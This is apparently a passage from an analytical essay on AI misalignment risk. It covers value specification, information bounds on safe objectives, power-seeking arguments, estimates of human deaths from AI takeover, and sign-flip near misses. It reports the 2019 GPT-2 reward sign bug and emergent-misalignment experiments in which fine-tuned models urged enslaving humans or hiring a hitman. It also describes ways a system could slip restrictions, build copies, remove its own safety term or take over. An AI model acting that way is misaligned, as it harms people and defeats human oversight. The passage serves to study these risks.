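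Grace compares human values to human faces, which could be called "fragile" in the same sense because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators don't leave out noses, and almost none of the artificial faces on a website she cites are obviously deformed, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person who writes down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes. Grace thinks that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

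Grace adds that human values are a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still disagree after long reflection. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that region would be no worse, in expectation, than one run by some other human. To argue that imperfect alignment would be bad, one therefore has to show that the error exceeds what people could accept, and nobody knows where that limit lies. Grace concedes that the acceptable error could be zero in some directions. She also sets aside the case where training produces a system that only pretends to have the intended goal, because its real goal could be almost anything.

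Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that he would take notice when the image a system rates as most face-like looks human. An image generator produces typical faces, so the frequency of its errors is what matters. When a system searches for the highest possible score, a single large error can determine what it finds. Suppose a learned scoring function is accurate for all but one of a million states, and it overrates that state so much that it scores highest. A system that picks states at random will choose it one time in a million, while one that searches every state for the highest score will choose it every time.

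The two positions are compatible as claims about machine learning, because a network can produce convincing faces even if the image that maximises a face detector's score looks grotesque. They differ on which task is the better model of an advanced AI. Someone who agrees with Soares expects a system that scores possible futures and searches for the one with the highest score, so its scoring has to be accurate even in strange cases that no training example covered. A defender of Grace can answer that developers don't have to build such a system, just as they don't make portraits by maximising a detector's score.

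Another weakness of the comparison is that people recognise faces almost without error, so they can give a system reliable examples, but they are much worse at judging whether a complicated plan would lead to a good future. A system that learned their judgements perfectly would learn their mistakes too, and a strong enough search could find a plan that people would approve and later regret.

### How much information a safe objective needs

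Marklund and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, every objective that carries too little information about people's preferences leads to catastrophe on average if the agent is capable enough. This is a broader result than a proof that bad proxies exist. As before, catastrophe means expected value below their safety threshold.

Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits that the objective has to carry:

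bits ≥ (1/A) × [V·log₂(V/B) + (1 − V)·log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))]

V is that threshold, and B is the baseline V̄ + σ̄/2, the average result of an arbitrary objective plus the allowance for luck. A is the highest attainability of any outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability V to one that lands heads with probability B.

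For a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the bracket is ½·log₂ 50 + ½·log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the most attainable outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being within reach, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so a designer who taught the system only through such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them. Lowering the baseline to one in a million raises the minimum only to about 9 million bits, but lowering attainability to one in a billion raises it to 2.3 billion.

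A simplified version of the proof shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which group that is, and the agent then picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. For the average result to reach the threshold, the objective therefore has to contain enough information to pick good outcomes across all the groups, which takes about 2.33 bits per group. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists a huge number of safe outcomes, nearly all of which will prove impossible.

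The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The objective scores outcomes only, and it stays fixed while the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- How good an outcome is by human preferences is unrelated to whether it is attainable.
- The values of different outcomes are independent of one another and follow the same distribution.

A total of 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs. That size alone is hardly prohibitive, though it is a minimum for information about preferences, and a much larger file may contain less of that information. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome, a complete record of what the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

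Their formula gives a total that large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Describing one particular outcome may take terabytes, but if one outcome in a hundred is safe, specifying some safe outcome takes fewer than 7 bits. At a threshold of 0.5, the bracket would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

The independence assumption is even harder to accept. It means that knowing how good one outcome is tells you nothing about any other, however similar. If someone told the coding agent that a blackout on Monday would be terrible, the agent would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Grace's case depends on the opposite idea, that a system can learn a general pattern from examples.

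Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it. They divide outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and different cells remain independent. The agent can now generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The formula is the same except that A is now the attainability of a whole cell, meaning the chance of reaching any outcome in it. Large cells are easier to reach, so the minimum could fall far.

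They argue that the minimum need not fall in practice, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, each policy leads to one definite outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, and the minimum stays at 2.3 million bits.

At the opposite extreme, suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the minimum falls to 3.7 bits. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes, and Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Whether a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information therefore depends on how closely the attainability of similar outcomes is linked, which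 nobody has measured.

Even if that link is strong, the bound covers only an objective that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its objective by observing people's reactions and asking about outcomes it is unsure of. In the simplified proof, a designer who could wait until the attainable group was known would need to supply information only about that group, and the minimum would drop from 2.3 million bits to 2.33 bits. This approach would help only if the agent asked before it acted and people could judge the outcomes it described. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a less capable agent can do better than the present with very little information.

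## Whether any goal pursued to the limit ends in human extinction

An agent that keeps asking people what they want might need only a modest description of their preferences. An indifferent system's objective doesn't depend on the answers, so it gives the system no reason to ask. Extinction is the outcome researchers most often predict for such a system. In the five-futures example, the conflict between the system's goal and human survival was an assumption. A general case for extinction requires an explanation of why most goals would conflict with human survival, including goals that have nothing to do with humans.

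### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik and colleagues call the general claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is the hypothesis that, for almost every goal people might give a system, humanity would die out if the system pursued that goal without limit. "Almost" allows for exceptions, such as the goal of shutting down immediately or a perfect description of human values. This version is "weak" because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so someone who thinks no real system will come near that limit can accept it and still expect humanity to survive.

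Kovarik and colleagues take no side on whether the hypothesis is true. They set out a representative argument for it in four steps:

1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because nobody can define concepts such as "happiness" or "being alive" in terms of basic physics. A system told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them.
2. A wrong goal rewards disruption, because a system can take apart almost anything for materials or energy. The pictures are harmless in themselves, but making as many as possible could mean dismantling the Earth.
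3. Enough disruption kills everyone, since people depend on their bodies and their environment. They would also object long before that point, which gives the system a reason to remove them early.
4. Restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful system.

They illustrate the last step with an imaginary robot that people have told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot that the instruction doesn't cover, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers never thought of.

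The second step depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on, help with a very wide range of final goals. This step is weaker for goals that a system can satisfy with few resources, although even a system with a modest production target can benefit from controlling its surroundings if it is penalised for missing the target. The fourth step is close to an assumption, because the hypothesis concerns systems of unlimited power.

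The argument can still apply to a system whose objective changes as people react. Kovarik and colleagues point out that continual training on human feedback amounts to maximising human approval over the long run, which a system could also pursue to the extreme.

### How much optimisation is fatal

Two claims that sound alike need separating:

- For every wrong goal, some amount of optimisation is fatal.
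- Some amount of optimisation is fatal for every wrong goal.

Suppose that, in the five-futures example, extinction starts with a chance of one in a million and the other four futures share the rest equally. A Boltzmann optimiser shares human values except that it scores extinction slightly higher than flourishing, which scores 1. The table shows how much power this optimiser and the indifferent system each need to make extinction more likely than not.

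| Objective | Power k at which extinction passes 50% | Chance of extinction at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (extinction 1, all else 0) | 14 | nearly 100% |
| Human values, but extinction scores 1.1 | 124 | nearly 100% |
| Human values, but extinction scores 1.01 | 1,243 | 8% |
| Human values, but extinction scores 1.001 | 12,429 | 0.001% |

The first claim is true in this example because every objective in the table is fatal at some power. The second is false because the power needed to be fatal grows tenfold each time the error shrinks by a factor of ten, so no single level of power is fatal for all such errors.

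If there were only finitely many wrong goals, and more power never made a fatal goal safe again, the largest of their fatal amounts of power would be fatal for all of them and both claims would hold. That would still be of little practical use, because developers running a system at k = 100 need to know where that system's limit lies and whether things would get noticeably worse before it got there. If so, people could raise the power gradually, stop at the first signs of harm and correct the goal. Kovarik and colleagues mention a "quantitative version" of the law that would estimate how much optimisation is safe for each goal, but they don't offer one.

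### Why simple models can't settle the question

Testing the hypothesis in the real world would be reckless unless one already knew it was false, so Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need to evaluate it. They derive a requirement for the model from each step of the argument. They compare the problem to a dispute over whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which a model with a stationary Moon can't help settle, however accurate it is otherwise.

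A model that could test the argument for extinction has to meet these conditions:

- Concepts that matter to people can't be basic parts of the model. An agent with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" reveals nothing about the difficulty of specifying values.
- The agent can modify or dismantle virtually anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way around restrictions. The model might contain other agents that react flexibly, let the agent copy itself, place every restriction inside the world the agent can alter, or include dynamics its designers don't know about.

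Whoever built or chose the model must also have tried to represent the real phenomenon. Chess, for example, is a poor model of medieval war, though it models the game itself accurately. Rigorous proofs also require that an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals in question and show that they are near-optimal.

Familiar toy models fail at least one of these tests. In the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an AI player found that it could score by going in circles, which the designers hadn't foreseen, but no outcome in the game represents human extinction. A copy of the Earth inside an ordinary shooting game would fail because most of the scenery is inert.

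The resource model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also falls short, because it assumes the analyst has a list of everything people value. In their example of a system that recommends content, someone with that list could tell the system to maximise whichever of the four features was lowest. The system would then settle at 5 for each feature, the best possible state. Real designers can't do this because they don't have the list.

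The real world meets every condition except the one about proofs. Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that met them all might be too complex for anyone to prove anything about it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real. This weakens the argument that someone would have proved the danger by now if it were real, but it isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might still make progress by studying parts of the problem separately.

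### Whether an indifferent system would need to kill anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Soares had already argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that indifference to people would be enough to make an AI kill them. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. If it enclosed the Sun to collect its energy, the Earth would freeze. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against a rival forever.

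Soares anticipates the reply that humans haven't killed all the cows. He notes that the number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and that many of the remaining horses are there because some people like horses. A capable enough system could rearrange a human trading partner's atoms into a better trading partner.

These reasons differ in strength. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If so, the biosphere's value as fuel is a weak reason to kill anyone. Losing the Sun or a livable climate would be far more dangerous.

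### From useful power to catastrophic power

Instrumental convergence shows at most that power would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that its defenders often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
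- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Money helps with most people's goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that an AI system could find power useful without being willing to ruin humanity to get it. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not necessarily dangerous. Defenders of the argument have to show that developers will build systems that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it.

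With enough power, though, even the tea-lover could be a threat. Suppose its objective counts cups of tea and adds a bonus of one trillion for leaving humans in control, and that leaving them in control reduces the tea it can make by 1%. If it can make ten trillion cups, it gives up 100 billion of them to get the bonus. If it can make a thousand trillion, it would lose ten trillion cups, which is more than the bonus is worth, so it takes over. Capping the total value of tea below the bonus would prevent this, but an objective without such a cap may look harmless until the system becomes more powerful.

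Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would take instructions as literally as they do in the old examples. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research and explained that its aim would be to save lives. This shows that the model could recognise a misstated goal and respond sensibly in conversation, but not what a system would do after training on a flawed score, because a system can know what people want without being motivated by it.

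Attempts to prove that AI will seek power have a similar gap. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which compares states by how many future options they leave open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three states. Once in the room, it can move freely between those states and stay in any of them. If four different rewards are randomly assigned to the four states, shutdown gets the highest only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, an agent that cares enough about the future enters the room.

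Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states, the highest reward lies there 75% of the time, and by the same reasoning most agents should go there and stay. If so, the danger has an easy fix. But if that conclusion is wrong because a sensible agent would treat the nine states as much the same, then counting options is a poor guide to behaviour.

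He adds that training doesn't distribute rewards at random. Someone helping an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but the number of crimes available doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one. In the theorem, power means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, rather than having power over people, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

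These objections weaken the case that developers will produce a system willing to destroy humanity. They are less reassuring about a system that is indifferent by definition, since it has no scruples to weigh against the benefits of power. A contributor to the online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* similarly argues that a unified and sufficiently powerful human who didn't care at all about anyone else's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control, perhaps even by causing extinction. The contributor finds the outcome hard to predict if the person is less unified or cares a little.

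### Cooperation and avoidance

Some critics expect even a badly misaligned system to cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because that is how most species with different interests live alongside one another. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves hunt rodents instead of the young monkeys. People protect bees for pollination and mostly swim away from jellyfish. On this view, greater capability makes extermination easier, but it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier, so capability alone doesn't make extermination more likely.

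The outcomes in these examples depend on what each side can replace and how else it could use the other's habitat. Humans are indifferent to most rainforest species and have wiped some out by clearing the forest. Bees would be less secure if a machine pollinated crops better than they do.

Many social scientists think both sides usually lose so much in a war that they would do better with a deal. Suppose people and an AI system are dividing one unit of resources, the system has a 90% chance of winning a war for all of it, and each side would lose 0.05 units from the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.85 to the system and 0.05 to humanity, so both prefer any peaceful division that leaves people with between 0.05 and 0.15. If the system were certain to win and would lose only a billionth of a unit from fighting, it would concede at most a billionth. Any deal also requires each side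 to trust the other to keep it, and a system that becomes stronger every year might have little reason to honour terms it accepted when it was weaker.

### Whether a slight concern would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in reply to Soares that a billionth of the resources within a superintelligent system's reach might be enough to keep humanity alive. He estimated that killing people would increase a system's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough for it to spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist.

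Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, not 99%. Elsewhere he gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one, which also implies 50%. He thinks mass death is more likely to result from war between AI systems, in which a few days' delay could be decisive, or from a weak system that can't secure its position without killing people, than from indifference. A system might also have an unusual preference, such as a preference for turning the Earth in particular into a data centre.

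Soares considers it moderately likely that a system would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he thinks it might build an improved imitation and let the original humans die, much as people who preserved nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. He thinks making a system care about actual people, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In a related exchange, he said he hadn't really tried to quantify his confidence that people would end up dead, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

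Christiano and Soares disagree partly about what human kindness shows. Christiano argues that humans are intelligent beings who care a little about weaker ones although nothing designed them to, so it would be odd to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. Soares answers that there are many ways to "satisfy the preferences" of a weaker being, and that most of them wouldn't leave people alive and recognisable. It is hard to generalise in either direction from humans alone, and AI training differs from evolution in ways that could make kindness more or less likely.

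Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort and very speculative. Given a takeover by misaligned AI, he puts extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all living people to die on average. His figures break down by cause:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
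| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Greenblatt expects that sparing people would delay an AI system's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. He thinks this would use up well under a billionth of the resources the system could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the system would have at least a small motive to accept this loss, either because it cares slightly about people or because someone else would reward it. That motive might not be enough if several AI systems were in an industrial race, or if the system was impatient. A system that valued each year 10% less than the year before would lose almost 0.9% of its total value from a month's delay, which is millions of times more than a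 billionth.

A tiny share of all resources can also be a huge amount in absolute terms. One reader of the notes imagined a system that scores each killing at −1, each star it can use at 1,000 and each star in human hands at 10. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it would never choose to give those people a star. If 10^20 stars were within reach, however, a delay that lost it a billionth of them would lose it 100 billion stars, and it would kill everyone to avoid that. To accept the delay, it would have to value each life at more than 12 stars. A slight concern for people is therefore enough only if it outweighs what the system could do with a billionth of everything. This reader put the chance that a system would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

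### Extinction, a remnant or survival without control

Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates cover misaligned systems in general, including those that care about people a little, so they can't be used as estimates for a strictly indifferent one. Greenblatt agrees that if such a system held effectively all power and nobody else gave it a reason to spare humans, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Extinction is the most likely result when a strictly indifferent system has overwhelming power and a goal that always benefits from more resources.

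The system is more likely to preserve some remnant of humanity if it expects to meet someone who values humans. Soares finds it plausible that it would store scans of people's brains and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt suggests that it might keep people in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or run them as digital copies using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Whether the copies count as survivors depends on whether a copy of a person is that person. Greenblatt counts copying as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

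Larger numbers of people could survive, though not in control, if the system's goal didn't reward rapid expansion or if it still needed human labour or cooperation. But an indifferent system that needed people would have reason to keep them only until it found a substitute that used fewer resources. The prospect of selling them could protect them for longer, though a system that kept people only to sell them would have no reason to treat them well unless the buyers cared how they lived. People can also lose control slowly, without any single strong optimiser.

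## Near misses and reversed objectives

An indifferent system has no reason to keep people alive or to make them suffer. A system whose objective concerns people but gets something about them wrong might keep them alive in misery. Some researchers therefore think that an objective close to human values, which they call a near miss, could lead to a worse outcome than one unrelated to those values. Catastrophic proxies exist in theory, but it remains an open question which mistakes could produce one in practice, and whether bringing an objective closer to human values makes those mistakes more likely.

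### One sign away

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* that developers should keep an AI's design far away from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. If they wrote down the human value function V exactly and built a system to maximise it, a single sign error would make the system maximise −V instead. The more faithfully V describes what people care about, the worse the result would be. An extortionist could also use a full description of V to work out the most effective threat. A system that maximises paperclips may kill everyone, but reversing its objective would only make it minimise paperclips.

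Yudkowsky considers the obvious fix of adding a decoy. The developers give the system the objective U = V + W, where W ranks writing one particular meaningless number on a piece of paper as the worst possible event. If the sign of U then flips, the system fills the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works at first. Suppose the system controls 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either suffering worth −1 or a piece of paper worth −1,000. If the system's objective is reversed, paper is worth +1,000 per unit and suffering only +1, so it uses all 100 units to make paper.

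Before any flip, the system's objective gives a universe of paper a score of −100,000 and a universe of suffering only −100. If the system can rewrite itself or build a successor, and it sees a small chance of a flip, it will prefer a successor without W, because W is the only thing that would cause anyone to make the paper. Deleting W removes that risk but exposes people to the universe of suffering, the outcome they would fear most. In Yudkowsky's terms, the objective isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that a system with this objective would choose to change it.

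He also suggests amending the patch so that W penalises an event that people don't care about but that would otherwise happen at least once in the history of the universe. The system would then have a reason to keep W, since a successor without it wouldn't prevent the event. The developers would have to set the weight of W so that prevention takes only a little of the system's effort. Even then, the system might calculate that deleting W leads to fewer of these events. If a flip has a one-in-a-million chance and would cause a trillion of them, keeping W means a million expected events, compared with about one if the system deletes it.

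### One label for everything bad

Yudkowsky's deeper solution is for early systems never to represent human values in full, and above all to leave out the parts that identify things people dislike more than death. The system he has in mind would carry out limited tasks and avoid all effects on the world except those its operators have approved. It would avoid terrible effects without containing a description of which effects are the most terrible, so flipping the sign of its objective wouldn't direct it towards anything worse than turning the world into paperclips.

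The same reasoning counts against telling an early system to learn everything people value, because whatever identifies the best outcomes also identifies the worst. But Yudkowsky thinks a system might safely learn from examples if people labelled both "dead" and "worse than dead" as just "bad".

The five-futures example can show how much one label would help. Suppose mass suffering starts with a chance of one in a million, the other four futures share the rest equally, and a Boltzmann optimiser has the human values with their signs reversed. At k = 30, it makes mass suffering almost certain. If the original objective had instead scored extinction and mass suffering both at 0, the reversed system would mostly produce extinction, and the chance of mass suffering would be about one in 260,000. Equal scores leave the relative odds of the two unchanged, so mass suffering stays rare. If the two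 had started out equally likely, they would have stayed equally likely, and the label would have given much weaker protection.

The label also has a drawback. When every attainable outcome is bad, a system with this objective does not rank quick extinction above endless suffering, even if the objective's sign is correct.

Yudkowsky considers it reasonable for developers to avoid any design close to one that would produce a fate worse than death. Such fates are extremely bad, and he hopes that far fewer designs lead to them than to extinction, as most simple objectives would merely kill everyone. He doesn't think developers can keep the same distance from extinction, because anything powerful enough to save the world is close in design to something that would destroy it, much as a calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close to one that answers −34. The best anyone can do to avoid extinction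 is prevent the errors that separate the two designs.

### Tomasik's near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, extends the argument beyond reversed signs in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He thinks many near-miss systems could cause far more suffering than a paperclip maximiser, because they would create many creatures resembling those that people sympathise with. He describes two cases:

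- In "SignFlip", a system with a perfect description of human values minimises them. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would protect against a stray cosmic ray, and independent teams could each specify the objective to catch a human slip.
- In "MisconfiguredMinds", people ask a system to create as many happy beings as possible. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly off, so it fills the universe with minds that suffer from something like severe depression or anxiety.

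The second case doesn't require a reversed objective, and Tomasik finds it slightly more realistic. It would produce much less suffering than the first with the same resources, because the system isn't optimising for suffering. It resembles the earlier case of an objective that included the number of living people but not their welfare, which led to a worse outcome than an objective that left people out altogether.

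Tomasik gives an everyday example of a near miss. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email, supposedly from Google, that warned him about hackers. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. Hackers had sent the email, and they got into the account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". A correct reply or gibberish would have done no harm.

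Tomasik then asks whether giving a system any concern about suffering could be harmful. If the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering it could contain, a system that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, while a reversed one would raise suffering to the maximum. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, the concern does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Someone who wants more of something rare, such as paperclips or happiness, has little to fear from a reversal, because little of it would exist by default.

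Which moral view is safest depends on the mistake. Someone who cares only about suffering and someone who weighs it against happiness would agree on the worst outcome in SignFlip. An objective that counted only happiness would be safer there, since reversing it would reward the absence of happiness but not pain. In MisconfiguredMinds, an objective that counted only suffering would be safer because it would give no reason to create vast numbers of happy minds.

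### A curve with a peak

Tomasik compares the effect of alignment research on near-miss risk to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most at some rate in between. Without alignment research, systems pursue something unrelated to people, so near misses don't happen. They don't happen with perfect research either, and the risk peaks somewhere between these extremes.

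In a crude model, a system's objective has probability a of involving human values at all and, if it does, the same probability a of capturing them exactly. The chance of a near miss is then a(1 − a), which rises from 9% at a = 0.1 to 25% at a = 0.5 and falls back to 9% at a = 0.9. Research that raises a therefore makes a near miss more likely until a reaches one half, and less likely after that. Nobody knows where the real peak lies, or whether present research is short of it or past it.

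The curve shows only the risk of near misses, and expected suffering from all causes may not follow it. Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly worse overall. A system that got human values slightly wrong might still avoid causing the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would run simulations full of it if they were useful. A near-miss system might also be wrong about what consciousness is and create far fewer conscious beings than a well-aligned one would. He thinks something like SignFlip could be terrible enough to make near misses worse overall even if it is very unlikely, but says he doesn't know enough to hold a firm opinion. He would prefer research aimed specifically at preventing near misses to any general increase or decrease in alignment research.

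### When a close objective is worse

Two invented objectives make the comparison exact. The remote one leads to extinction 98.9% of the time, flourishing 1% of the time and mass suffering, as a side effect, 0.1% of the time. The close one leads to extinction 10% of the time, mass suffering with probability q, and flourishing otherwise.

Let extinction be worth 0, flourishing 1 and mass suffering −M. The remote objective has an expected value of 0.01 − 0.001M, and the close one 0.9 − q − qM. They are equal when

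q = (0.89 + 0.001M) / (1 + M)

Above that value of q, the remote objective is better.

| How bad mass suffering is, compared with how good flourishing is | Chance of mass suffering at which the order flips |
|---|---|
| Equally (M = 1) | 44.6% |
| 10 times | 8.2% |
| 100 times | 0.98% |
| 1,000 times | 0.19% |
| Only suffering counts | 0.1% |

Someone who gives suffering and happiness equal weight would choose the close objective unless it was nearly as likely to produce mass suffering as flourishing. Someone who wants only to minimise suffering would switch to the remote objective once the close one's chance of mass suffering passed one in a thousand, which is the remote objective's own chance. For this person, the close objective's 90% chance of flourishing has no value in itself and could even count against it. If a flourishing future contained more than about 0.11% as much suffering as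 the mass-suffering one, they would choose the remote objective even if q were zero.

The last row also assumes that accidental suffering is as bad as suffering a system sets out to cause. If the accidental kind were a thousandth as bad, the threshold on the suffering-only view would fall to one in a million. The decision would then depend on two tiny probabilities and a ratio between them, and nobody can measure any of these for a future AI. On the equal-weight view, a rough estimate of q would be enough.

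### The sign error of 2019

A reversed objective has occurred in a real training run. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes training a language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to continue text in ways that people liked. Human raters saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the reward. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's writing kept the text natural.

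While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI says this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and the model kept writing natural language while optimising for negative sentiment. Perhaps the reward already included the penalty, so the two flips cancelled for the penalty and left only the raters' preferences reversed.

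The raters' instructions said to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that had gone wrong, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop production by pulling a cord.

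Training with this kind of penalty would ideally produce the Boltzmann optimiser from the earlier examples, with the original model's distribution of outputs as the starting point. The reversed model was therefore a small value-minimising system, although the "values" were ratings of short passages. The result supports Yudkowsky's concern in one respect, because the instructions had singled out a worst kind of text and the reversed model produced it. But that text was far from the worst thing a language model could write. The raters' rule worked somewhat like an accidental decoy, which the model could not remove.

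One incident is not enough to estimate how often such errors happen, but it shows that a system can remain fluent after a sign is flipped. This makes the mistake more dangerous than one that produces gibberish.

### Bad code and broad malice

More recent experiments have produced something like a reversed objective without any flipped sign. *Emergent Misalignment* first described the effect in 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. None of the answers mentioned the holes.

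After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Some of its answers to other questions also claimed that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or suggested that a user tired of her husband hire a hitman. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

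In control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause this misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, but left those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. Misalignment appeared again, most strongly when the test questions had the same format as the training examples.

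The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original rate of 20% fell to 6% on a wider set of 48 questions. Nadaf also repeated the code experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while the supposedly harmless classroom version led to them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The answers no longer showed the difference that had suggested intent mattered, although a more sensitive measurement of the first training step still detected it.

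### Features that control the effect

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns, or features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after harmful training, then tested what each one did. Researchers can "steer" a model by adding a feature to its internal activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

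Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the team called the "toxic persona", normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features involve sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text. In their view, playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, which also affects the model's answers on many other subjects.

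Reinforcement learning experiments give this account some support. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than thousands of written answers, yet rewarding a model for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues conclude that the broader misbehaviour may be "easy to specify" because the model already represents it.

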